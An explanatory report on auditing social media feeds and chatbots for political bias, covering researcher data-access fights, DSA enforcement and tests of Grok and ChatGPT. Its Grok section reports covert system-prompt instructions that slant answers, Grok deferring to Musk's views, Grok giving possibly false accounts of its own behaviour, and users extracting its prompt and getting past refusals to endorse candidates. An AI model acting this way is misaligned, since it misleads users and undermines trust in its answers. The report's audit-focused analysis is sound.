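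Facebook also changed a great deal. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked more than five million posts from 40 news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to other pages rose. Reactions to news recovered after Meta reversed course in 2025. A repeat of the feed experiment in 2024 would therefore have tested an algorithm that showed far less news.

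Munger concludes that governments should regulate platforms proactively instead of waiting for studies to establish their effects. The speed at which platforms change is a good reason not to assume that a result from 2020 still applies to Facebook. But it doesn't settle whether to regulate proactively, since rules written for one version of a feed can also go out of date.

### A record of the system under test

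The emergency measures made the 2020 result hard to interpret even as a description of 2020, which is a more immediate problem than ageing. Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could adjust its algorithm to look better. There is no sign that Meta did so here, since the measures applied far beyond the experiment and the risk of unrest after the election was real. However, an auditor who sees only the results cannot tell whether a system always behaves well or its owner changed it for the study.

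An audit therefore needs a dated record of the system's state during the test. For the feed experiment, the record would have listed when each emergency measure began and ended, which posts it affected, and whether it applied to both groups. Lowering a post's rank would have affected mainly the ranked feed, while deleting the post would have removed it from both. Someone other than the company would have to check the record against internal logs, which assessors working inside a company could do more easily than visiting academics.

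Meta could have gone further by keeping a third group of users on the ranked feed as it stood in September 2020. Comparing them with users on the current ranked feed would have directly measured the effect of later ranking changes. Meta might reasonably have refused, because this would have meant knowingly showing some people more false election claims to improve an experiment, a risk to users that a change log would not have carried.

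## Disputes over data: who may look, and on what terms

Meta invited academics into its 2020 election project and decided which data they could use. Uninvited researchers can collect what users see without the company's permission, or rely on a law that requires the company to share data. French prosecutors have opened a criminal inquiry. Platforms have resisted all of these efforts, and people often take this as a sign that a company is hiding something.

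### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Facebook keeps a public archive of political advertisements, and researchers at New York University wanted to combine it with information about whom advertisers were targeting. They built a browser extension, Ad Observer, that let volunteers share the advertisements in their Facebook feeds. From September 2020 the team published its data on a website, Ad Observatory.

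Shortly before that year's election, Facebook demanded that the project's leaders, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, stop using the extension and take down their results (Flux, 2021). They carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. Clark (2021) explained the company's decision in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, saying that the project had collected data by unauthorised means, in breach of Facebook's terms of service, and that the company had privacy duties under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

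Facebook had cause to be nervous about research. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a supposedly academic app had harvested data from millions of users for a political consultancy, and Facebook paid a $5 billion fine. But its legal argument for the shutdown was weak. The FTC denied that its rules were the reason, according to NYU's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back*. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* points out that the "users" whose data the extension collected without consent were advertisers, whose ads were already public.

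Facebook also left the extension running, according to The Markup. It shut the researchers' personal accounts, which cut them off from Facebook's public research tools but did little to protect anyone's privacy. Edelson said the shutdown came hours after the team told Facebook they were studying disinformation about the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The timing could be a coincidence, since the dispute was already about nine months old. Even if it was not, a company might want to stop embarrassing research about misinformation without having any political agenda of its own.

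### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation. CCDH had scraped X, using software to collect posts automatically, and then criticised the company for leaving up posts that CCDH considered disinformation. X argued that the scraping broke its terms of service and that CCDH had run a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers.

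A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains that the case concerned whether companies can use contract claims to punish criticism and recover damages for harm to their reputation. The judge wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (quoted in Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X said it would appeal.

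The ruling meant only that X could not make CCDH pay for collecting some of X's data. It did not decide whether CCDH's research was accurate or give anyone a right to the data. A small organisation might still avoid scraping X, because even a failed lawsuit is expensive to defend against.

### What Article 40 provides

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges "very large" online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to share data with researchers by two routes.

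| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| What it covers | Data that anyone can see in the platform's interface, in real time where technically possible | Internal data that the research needs |
| Who approves a request | The platform | A national regulator |
| Must the researcher belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
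| Must the researcher publish the results free of charge? | No | Yes |

On both routes, researchers must be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what their project needs. Under the law, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the research must also help to detect, identify and understand "systemic risks" in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, and harm to elections and public debate. Researchers don't have to show that any harm has happened. But a covert political aim is not a separate category of risk, so someone who suspects one would have to propose a study of its possible effects, for example on an election.

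An application for non-public data goes through several steps:

1. The researcher applies to a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its European base. The home regulator can only give a first opinion. The regulator where the platform is based makes the decision, and for most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
2. If the regulator approves, it declares the applicant a "vetted researcher" for that project and sends the platform a formal request for the data.
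3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets.
4. A platform that objects must propose another way of meeting the researcher's need. The regulator decides within a further 15 days.

Under the European Commission's detailed rules for this route, platforms may suggest how researchers should access each kind of data, but these suggestions do not bind the regulator. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, a platform in Ireland can also appeal against the whole request, and the procedure allows mediation. A determined company could therefore delay access considerably.

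This route could in principle give outsiders evidence they have lacked, such as a log of changes to a ranking system. The company would probably call the log a trade secret, but it would then have to offer an alternative, perhaps letting researchers read it in a secure environment. Researchers have barely begun to use this route. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most of the applications were about social media, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features.

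Regulators have stronger powers. Article 40 lets them demand data to check whether a platform obeys the law, and they can require the platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system.

### Democracy Reporting International's case against X

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit, has twice sued X over public data. Before the first suit, it asked X for figures such as the reach, likes and shares of posts to study possible influence on Germany's February 2025 election, and X refused. A Berlin court initially ordered X to share the data but lifted the order in May 2025 because DRI had waited too long to bring an urgent claim. The court still accepted that researchers could sue in Germany, as Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group that had supported the case, explains in *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the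 EU* (2025).

DRI moved faster before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. It planned to look for foreign interference and networks of fake accounts, set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge ruled that German courts had no jurisdiction. The Berlin Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 17 February and ordered X to provide the data until 30 June, with no limit on volume.

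Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, describe the arguments. All three work for DRI or the civil rights group, so theirs is the winning side's account. X made several objections:

- **Jurisdiction:** X's European company is in Ireland, so X wanted DRI to sue there. The court treated the refusal of data as a civil wrong, which let DRI sue in Germany.
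- **Eligibility:** X argued that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was "an activist organization with political objectives". The court found neither limit in the law.
- **Privacy:** X said DRI's data protection measures were inadequate but did not identify a specific fault. The court accepted DRI's plan to restrict and secure access.

The court also held that researchers can enforce Article 40(12) themselves instead of waiting for the Commission to act. The ruling does not bind other German courts, although they often follow higher courts.

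MyJoyOnline reports that Musk responded on X, "We are open-sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want." But the code does not contain data on the reach of posts about the Hungarian election, so publishing it could not have met the request. The requested data could help DRI find fake accounts, but DRI would also need a chronological feed for comparison to tell whether X's ranking favoured a Hungarian party.

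Critics also questioned the plaintiffs' independence. The European Conservative's *Berlin Court Orders X to Hand Over Hungarian Election Data* called them "EU-backed" and raised concerns about national sovereignty. X's lawyers argued in court that the research was itself a way to interfere in elections.

### The Commission's decision against X

X had also turned away many other researchers. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. One third was for failing to give researchers access to public data, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate archive of advertisements.

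A committee of the US House of Representatives obtained the full decision and published it in January 2026 as evidence of European "censorship". *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) found that the decision mostly describes administrative failures at X. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. Three employees later handled them part-time. In May 2024 the acceptance rate was 4.7%. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but expected applicants to answer within two weeks. It also sometimes asked for more information on one point, then rejected the application on another.

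The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of the law. X had turned down researchers outside the EU and projects that did not deal "directly and exclusively" with risks in the EU. The Commission decided that a researcher's location does not matter and that a study may cover other regions if this helps explain European risks. It also found that X could not charge for access or forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data.

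On 16 February 2026, X, its parent company X.AI Holdings and Musk each challenged the decision at the EU's General Court, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, X called the investigation superficial and the Commission's reading of the law "tortured", and alleged "prosecutorial bias". *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal* (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026) reports that X also argues that restricted access to the Commission's evidence made it hard to prepare a defence. The court had not ruled by early December 2026.

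Under a plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026, X has agreed to process researchers' applications faster, charge nothing and remove the ban on scraping by eligible researchers from its terms of service. It has until about mid-January 2027 to make these changes, and an external audit will follow. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. X has not promised to stop blocking scrapers by technical means.

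The Commission fined X for obstructing research, not for anything researchers had found, so the decision doesn't mean that X's algorithm is politically biased.

### The French criminal inquiry

In France, the dispute concerns X's algorithm itself. The Paris prosecutor's office received two complaints in January 2025. In one, Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, alleged that Musk had intervened personally in the running of X and that changes to the algorithm had reduced the diversity of opinions on the platform. In the other, a public official responsible for cybersecurity alleged that a major change had filled X with hateful political content and was meant to skew French debate, as Courthouse News reports.

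By July 2025 Paris prosecutors had opened a full investigation into suspicions that X's algorithm had been manipulated for foreign interference. According to X, they asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all posts so that experts could examine them. X refused the request. It named the experts as David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi and called them biased. Panahi denied any involvement. The prosecutor's office said it was not asking for private user data, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Paris officials clarify probe focuses on Musk's X algorithm, not personal information* (2025).

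X's objection had some basis. An expert who dislikes a company may choose the measure or period that makes it look worst, and the first complaint came from a politician from a party that X's users often attack. But these concerns are a better reason to use different experts, or to add a second team chosen by X, than to have no examination.

The prosecutors had stronger powers than any auditor. In February 2026 they searched X's Paris office and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Musk did not appear. He has called the inquiry politically motivated, and he welcomed a report that US justice officials had refused to help the French, according to Fortune (2026).

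Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges in May. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. French law reserves this status for suspects against whom there is serious or consistent evidence, and a trial does not necessarily follow. According to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026), Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling in a forthcoming book in late August for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

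The case also now covers much more than the algorithm. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) lists nine suspected offences, several of which concern sexual images or Holocaust denial generated by X's chatbot, Grok. The one closest to the original complaints is "falsification of the operation of an automated data processing system". French prosecutors usually charge hackers with this offence, so the judges may have to decide whether a company can commit it by changing its own software. Evidence of the other offences would not support the claim about the algorithm, and the prosecutors have not published any finding that Musk biased it.

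If investigators found emails or records of ranking changes in the search, they could still establish an aim. But criminal investigations are slow and largely secret, and a court may convict or acquit on narrow legal grounds without determining what the algorithm did.

### What researchers receive

Even researchers who gain access may not get the data they need. Several platforms offer research interfaces, which let approved researchers search public data with their own software. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared two of these interfaces with what users see. They ran one sock puppet account on Instagram during the 2024 US campaign and another on TikTok during the 2025 German campaign, and saved everything the platforms sent to the accounts, more than 4,000 posts. They then looked for the same posts in the research interfaces.

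On Instagram, 49.35% of the posts came from accounts with too few followers for Meta's interface to include them. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that some of these posts had already been viewed millions of times. A study that relied on the interface would therefore miss some of the posts most relevant to an election.

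The interfaces also omit much of the information attached to each post. TikTok sends 186 data fields to a user's browser but gives researchers only 32. Many of the missing fields may be technical details of no interest to an auditor, but an auditor who suspects covert suppression would want the missing labels that show when the platform has moderated a post, ranked it lower or made it harder to share.

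These figures come from only two accounts, and both companies have since changed their rules on what counts as public. Separately, the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok are breaking Article 40(12) because their procedures are burdensome and their data is incomplete or unreliable.

Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, examined TikTok's research interface more closely. They collected 6,373 videos by 14 British and American comedians from 2020 to 2022 and compared the interface's records with those from a commercial service and from manual checks. The interface found more videos than the other methods and supplied 22 variables, eight of which were unavailable elsewhere.

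TikTok's interface supplied transcripts for only about 10% of the videos, and more of them for American men than for other creators. For most creators the earliest transcripts date from 2021 or 2022, so TikTok may not have transcribed older videos. The interface also gave lower view counts than the manual checks did, but higher counts of comments and shares. A video normally gains all three over time, so a difference in collection dates cannot easily explain both errors. An auditor who divided comments by views to find out which party's videos provoked more discussion would get inflated rates. This would matter most if the errors differed between parties, but a study of comedians cannot show whether they do.

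Sock puppets provide an independent check on the official data, but platforms make them hard to create. KInIT's *Hidden struggles of auditing social platforms* describes the obstacles on TikTok. A new account requires the mobile app or a Google account, which requires a smartphone. Buying a phone for every puppet is expensive, so auditors try to imitate phones with software, and the app checks the device's identification numbers, sensors and files for signs of this. A puppet that gets through may still receive a "shadow ban", which hides its activity from other users without notifying its owner. An auditor might then mistake the platform's response to a suspected bot for its treatment of a political opinion.

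KInIT accepts that such defences are reasonable, because spammers and scammers use the same methods as honest auditors. But platforms offer those auditors no practical alternative.

### The companies' reasons

**Privacy** is the most common reason for refusing access. Even when individual posts are public, a searchable collection of a million posts can reveal things people never meant to disclose, such as their health or sexuality. Bai and Gu warn that combining engagement data with other datasets could identify individuals. Secure environments, like the one Meta uses, reduce this risk but also make errors harder to find. For instance, Meta replaces the identification numbers of posts, so Bekavac and Mayer could not look up Instagram posts directly and had to match some by hand.

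X's own conduct undermined its confidentiality argument. It refused data to researchers while selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

**Security, trade secrets and gaming** are stronger arguments against access when auditors want internal data. If spammers know that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, they can buy replies. Competitors could copy a successful ranking model. These are good reasons not to publish live settings or trained models, but there would be much less risk in letting a few researchers inspect them under a duty of confidentiality. X has also weakened its own case for secrecy by publishing parts of its code.

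Political motives are a concern because many auditors are committed to a cause. CCDH campaigns against platforms, and DRI exists to promote democracy, which its critics regard as a political position. Yet excluding everyone with an opinion would exclude most people willing to do the work, including conservative groups who think platforms favour the left. A better protection is to require auditors to register their plans and share their methods, and to give their opponents the same data. Researchers also face political pressure. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the US House committee published unredacted names of European disinformation researchers, and that some people involved in enforcing the DSA face US sanctions.

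### What a refusal shows

A refusal is weak evidence of a hidden agenda, because honest companies also have reasons to refuse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a platform with a covert tilt would refuse a request 95% of the time and a platform without one would refuse 80% of the time. A refusal is then about 1.2 times as likely if there is a tilt, so a reader who put the chance of a tilt at 10% should raise it to just under 12%. Agreement would be more informative. A platform with a tilt would agree 5% of the time and one without would agree 20% of the time, so the reader's estimate would fall from 10% to just under 3%.

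The high refusal rate for honest platforms is realistic. CCDH says that it asked each large platform for its 1,000 most-viewed posts, a deliberately easy request under Article 40(12), and that every one refused (*EU's X Fine Isn't a Threat to Free Speech*, Tech Policy Press). It is unlikely that all of them were hiding a political agenda. Similarly, when X was rejecting about 95% of applications, a researcher whose application was rejected learned almost nothing about what the study would have found.

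A refusal is more suspicious if it is selective. If a company shares data on health, advertising and child safety but rejects a similar request about one party's reach, general caution does not explain the difference. A refusal is also more suspicious if the company turns down every safeguard that would meet its stated concern. For example, a company's objection to particular experts is easier to believe if it proposes others.

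Facebook cited the FTC order and X cited confidentiality, but neither reason was convincing, so the companies probably had others. Those could include saving money, avoiding bad headlines or keeping advertisers, so a bad excuse is weak evidence of a hidden agenda. CCDH's reports, for example, threatened X's income whether or not its algorithm favoured anyone.

A company that has blocked an examination cannot cite the lack of findings as proof of its innocence, because auditors who are not allowed to look will find nothing whether or not there is a hidden agenda.

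## Grok and ChatGPT: chatbots accused of taking sides

A platform can withhold its data from researchers, but anyone can question a chatbot, and many chatbots display their web searches and a version of their reasoning. In 2025 these displays helped users uncover several political problems with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. The evidence showed some of what had caused the skewed answers, as well as the skew itself.

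### How users caught Grok

When users asked Grok 3 in February 2025 who spread the most misinformation on X, its displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was in the system prompt. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it because they thought it would help, and xAI removed it.

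On 14 May, Grok's account on X began answering posts about baseball, television and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted the same claim. Grok wrote in some replies that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject. This was weak evidence, because chatbots can give false explanations of their own behaviour. xAI then admitted that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

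The admission shows that a person deliberately gave Grok a political instruction that users could not see, but not who did it or whether anyone senior approved. xAI blamed an employee in February and an unauthorised change in May. Careless controls would explain both incidents, but so would a company blaming its staff for something its leaders wanted. xAI did not publish a log of who made and approved each change, which would have helped outsiders decide between these explanations.

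The May instruction was also clumsy. If it had affected only replies to questions about South Africa, they might have looked like the model's ordinary output, and users might never have noticed.

The July episode, in which Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions, came to light through its search log. Simon Willison, a programmer, asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". Willison also got Grok to print its system prompt, which contained no instruction to consult Musk. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, so it searched for what xAI or Musk thought. The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs.

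The search log is good evidence that Musk's views could influence the answers, but it is weaker evidence about intent than the May admission. xAI could have trained the model to defer to Musk, which would not show up in the prompt. An accident seems more likely, because a company that wanted to do this secretly would be unlikely to let users see the searches.

Published prompts are useful too, but they can be incomplete. In early July 2025, xAI's public prompt file included an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. The company later blamed outdated instructions that a separate code update had brought back for 16 hours, so someone who read only the public file could have identified the wrong cause.

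### Forced to name a candidate

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Convovo tested which party OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 would choose if they had to pick one. Convovo is a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, and SpaceXAI is the current name of Musk's AI company. Convovo asked each model who the user should vote for in a given race and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports the results that made headlines. Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time, and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time.

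These percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives fuller counts from Convovo's published data. The main sample covered 479 races for Congress and state governor, and the researchers asked each model about every race three times. The smaller numbers in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
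| Another candidate or unclear | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Even when refusals are counted, GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% of its answers and Grok recommended a Republican in 66%. The candidates' local popularity does not explain these leanings, since GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Parikh found one exception for Grok, which was more likely to suggest the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

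However, a forced choice measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong. If a model rated every Democrat 5.1 out of 10 and every Republican 5.0, it would pick the Democrat every time. Asking about 479 races does not solve this, because the same slight preference could decide all of them.

Convovo's question also left out any information about the voter, which normally matters most, so the models had to rely on their training, their instructions or whatever they found online. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports another experiment, in which researchers asked models for voting advice in Japanese on behalf of 36,300 invented voters. Changing a voter's stance on a single issue moved the chance that a model would recommend a given party by 50 to 98 percentage points.

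### Web sources and hidden text

Both models could search the web, but they found different sources. Grok often used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but its results also included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT also tended to look up healthcare and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes ignored the Republican candidate entirely.

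At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races without web search, this time including the candidates' names in the question. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

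The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, since the lean persisted without any sources. The one about Grok is less certain. Its 27 refusals show only that it did not reveal a preference without the web, not that it had none. The researchers later ran all 479 races without search, and Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, compared with 43 for GPT. But as 林 points out, this version differed from the main test both in removing search and in supplying the candidates' names and parties, and either change could have affected the refusals. A cleaner test would supply the names in both versions and change only whether search is on.

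Even if Grok's sources determine its choices, something made it look for those sources. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for reasons to justify an existing lean. The search tool could also rank conservative pages highly. But Grok does not favour conservative sources for every question. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read when answering voters' questions about the 2026 Senate races, and says in summary that Grok "loves reading the New York Times".

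Another possible influence is text that nobody outside the company has seen. Every request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 English words) that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions", and Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) treats them as a reason to ask what steers Grok's political answers.

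They could be harmless. A model needs to be told the date, how to use its search tool and which requests to refuse, and this could easily take 900 words. If the same text accompanied the requests without search, it was not enough by itself to make Grok recommend Republicans. But after the events of 2025, it is fair to ask SpaceXAI to publish the text. A line in it favouring Republicans would be much stronger evidence of intent than the 952 recommendations.

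### The developer interface and the app

OpenAI objected that Convovo had not tested ChatGPT. The researchers had used the API (application programming interface), which lets developers send questions to a model from their software. The consumer apps add the company's instructions and features. When Convovo put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused to choose.

This objection works well against any claim that ChatGPT was telling millions of people to vote for Democrats. It is weaker against the claim that the model has a political lean, because a rule against endorsing candidates can hide a preference without removing it. Parikh later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched those from the API.

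*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, came closer to testing what people actually see. Researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last four days before the midterms, a browser extension sent political questions through each person's own account. It asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off, so the researchers could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. Two AI models, which were not told which answers had used memory, then rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

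The AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In Convovo's test, GPT named someone in 78% of its answers. The wording explains part of this gap, since the Princeton questions did not forbid hedging. But the apps refused to answer Convovo's exact question, which shows that the interface matters too.

ChatGPT's answers did have a subtler slant. With memory on, they moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. One Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 to −3, and the answer with memory on recommended the Democratic candidate.

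These results are preliminary, and the average effect is small. They also don't fit well with a plot to help one party, which should push all users in the same direction, whereas ChatGPT seems to have adapted to the person asking. But the comparison measures only what memory adds, so all the answers could still share a lean. An auditor who used only the API would miss this kind of personalisation.

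### Thirty words on policy

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six models about policy issues such as taxes, health care and the death penalty. It limited answers to 30 words and asked for language a ninth-grader could understand. It counted how often an answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the figures for the four best-known companies.

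| Company | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google | 7% | 93% | 0% |

OpenAI's model gave only one purely right-leaning answer, about 3% of its total, so each model must have answered about 30 questions. Grok therefore gave about 12 purely left-leaning answers and 10 purely right-leaning ones, a difference too small to show that it leans left. The evidence is much clearer for OpenAI's model, which gave roughly 24 purely left-leaning answers and only one purely right-leaning one.

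The 30-word limit makes one-sided answers more likely because it leaves little room for a second argument. But Google's model still gave both sides almost every time, so the limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers. The test also differs from ordinary use, since few people ask for political advice that short.

A bigger problem is that a balanced answer is not always accurate. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Google's model offered an argument in favour. The test counts that as balance, though many readers would prefer the one-sided answer. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for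 AI* similarly argues that if one side has better facts and arguments, a neutral chatbot should sometimes change people's minds.

The Decoder also noticed that Grok took a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Musk's public views. It suggests that somebody deliberately intervened on that topic. This is possible, given Grok's history, but Grok gave about ten right-leaning answers, and at least one was likely to be about a subject Musk cares about. Grok 4's behavior in 2025 had also shown that a model could pick up Musk's opinions without a written instruction.

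### The companies' own tests

In replies to the Post, Google said its Gemini models avoid favouring any ideology, Anthropic said it trains its model Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, and OpenAI said it works to measure and reduce bias, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*.

Some AI developers have published measurements of political bias. Anthropic's November 2025 test uses pairs of requests that ask for the same help from opposite political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model counts as even-handed if the two answers are equally good. Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

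A company that grades its own product has a conflict of interest, though Anthropic ranked two competitors above itself and published the test so that others could run it. An AI model grades the answers, so the results can also depend on which model is used. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and a GPT model disagreed about some pairs of answers. Claude marked a pair down if both answers were helpful but one was more persuasive or had better evidence, and it seems to have given this difference more weight than the GPT model did.

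AI graders may also be politically biased. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Using judges from two companies, as the Princeton researchers did, helps only if the two judges don't make the same error.

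OpenAI published its own evaluation in October 2025, based on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. Because that figure covers all replies, and most people ask ChatGPT about things like homework and recipes, it is a poor measure of how often a political question gets a slanted answer.

### Why the verdicts disagree

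Depending on the test, Grok is one of the most even-handed models, has no clear lean, or overwhelmingly favours Republicans. The tests covered different versions of Grok (4, 4.3 and 4.7), so the model may have changed. But all three results could also be true of a single model. A model can argue equally well for both sides, which is what Anthropic's test measures, and still favour the same party whenever it has to choose, which is what Convovo's test measures.

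Vetto, a company that runs its own benchmarks, tested chatbots in long conversations about Brazil's 2026 election. Two of its criteria are hard to judge from a single short answer: whether a chatbot covered the two leading candidates in comparable depth, and whether it kept its position when an emotional user pressed it.

Researchers can also measure slant by asking people to rate answers instead of counting arguments. In a study by Stanford and Dartmouth researchers, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Google's models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, which matches the Post's findings. An instruction to be neutral significantly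 reduced the perceived lean. A company can therefore change its results by adding a sentence to the system prompt, and an audit of the API may not include that sentence.

Anyone who accuses a chatbot of bias needs to specify what it should have done instead. Someone who thinks a chatbot should never recommend a candidate will be satisfied with the ChatGPT app but alarmed by the API. To judge whether a chatbot helps both sides equally, an auditor should compare its responses to matching requests on behalf of each side, because forcing it to choose between them doesn't test that.

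### How a lean can arise by accident

Some political views are more common than others in the text that models learn from, and further training can strengthen the pattern. Researchers who compared models before and after this further training found that it generally increased a liberal lean. If human raters slightly prefer answers that sound inclusive or cautious, training will repeatedly reinforce such answers, even if no rater is thinking about political parties. Models may also inherit a lean from older models whose output they are trained on.

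Web search can also bias a chatbot's answers. In Convovo's test, GPT made heavy use of the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, all of which have content deals with OpenAI. Those deals have an obvious commercial purpose, but they could still affect which candidate looks better. Grok's use of X may have a similar effect in the other direction, since several audits found that X's feed favoured conservative posts.

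Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, is the best sign that a left lean can arise unintentionally. Gab says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers in the Post's test gave only left-leaning arguments. OpenAI's similar lean is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI wanted a liberal chatbot.

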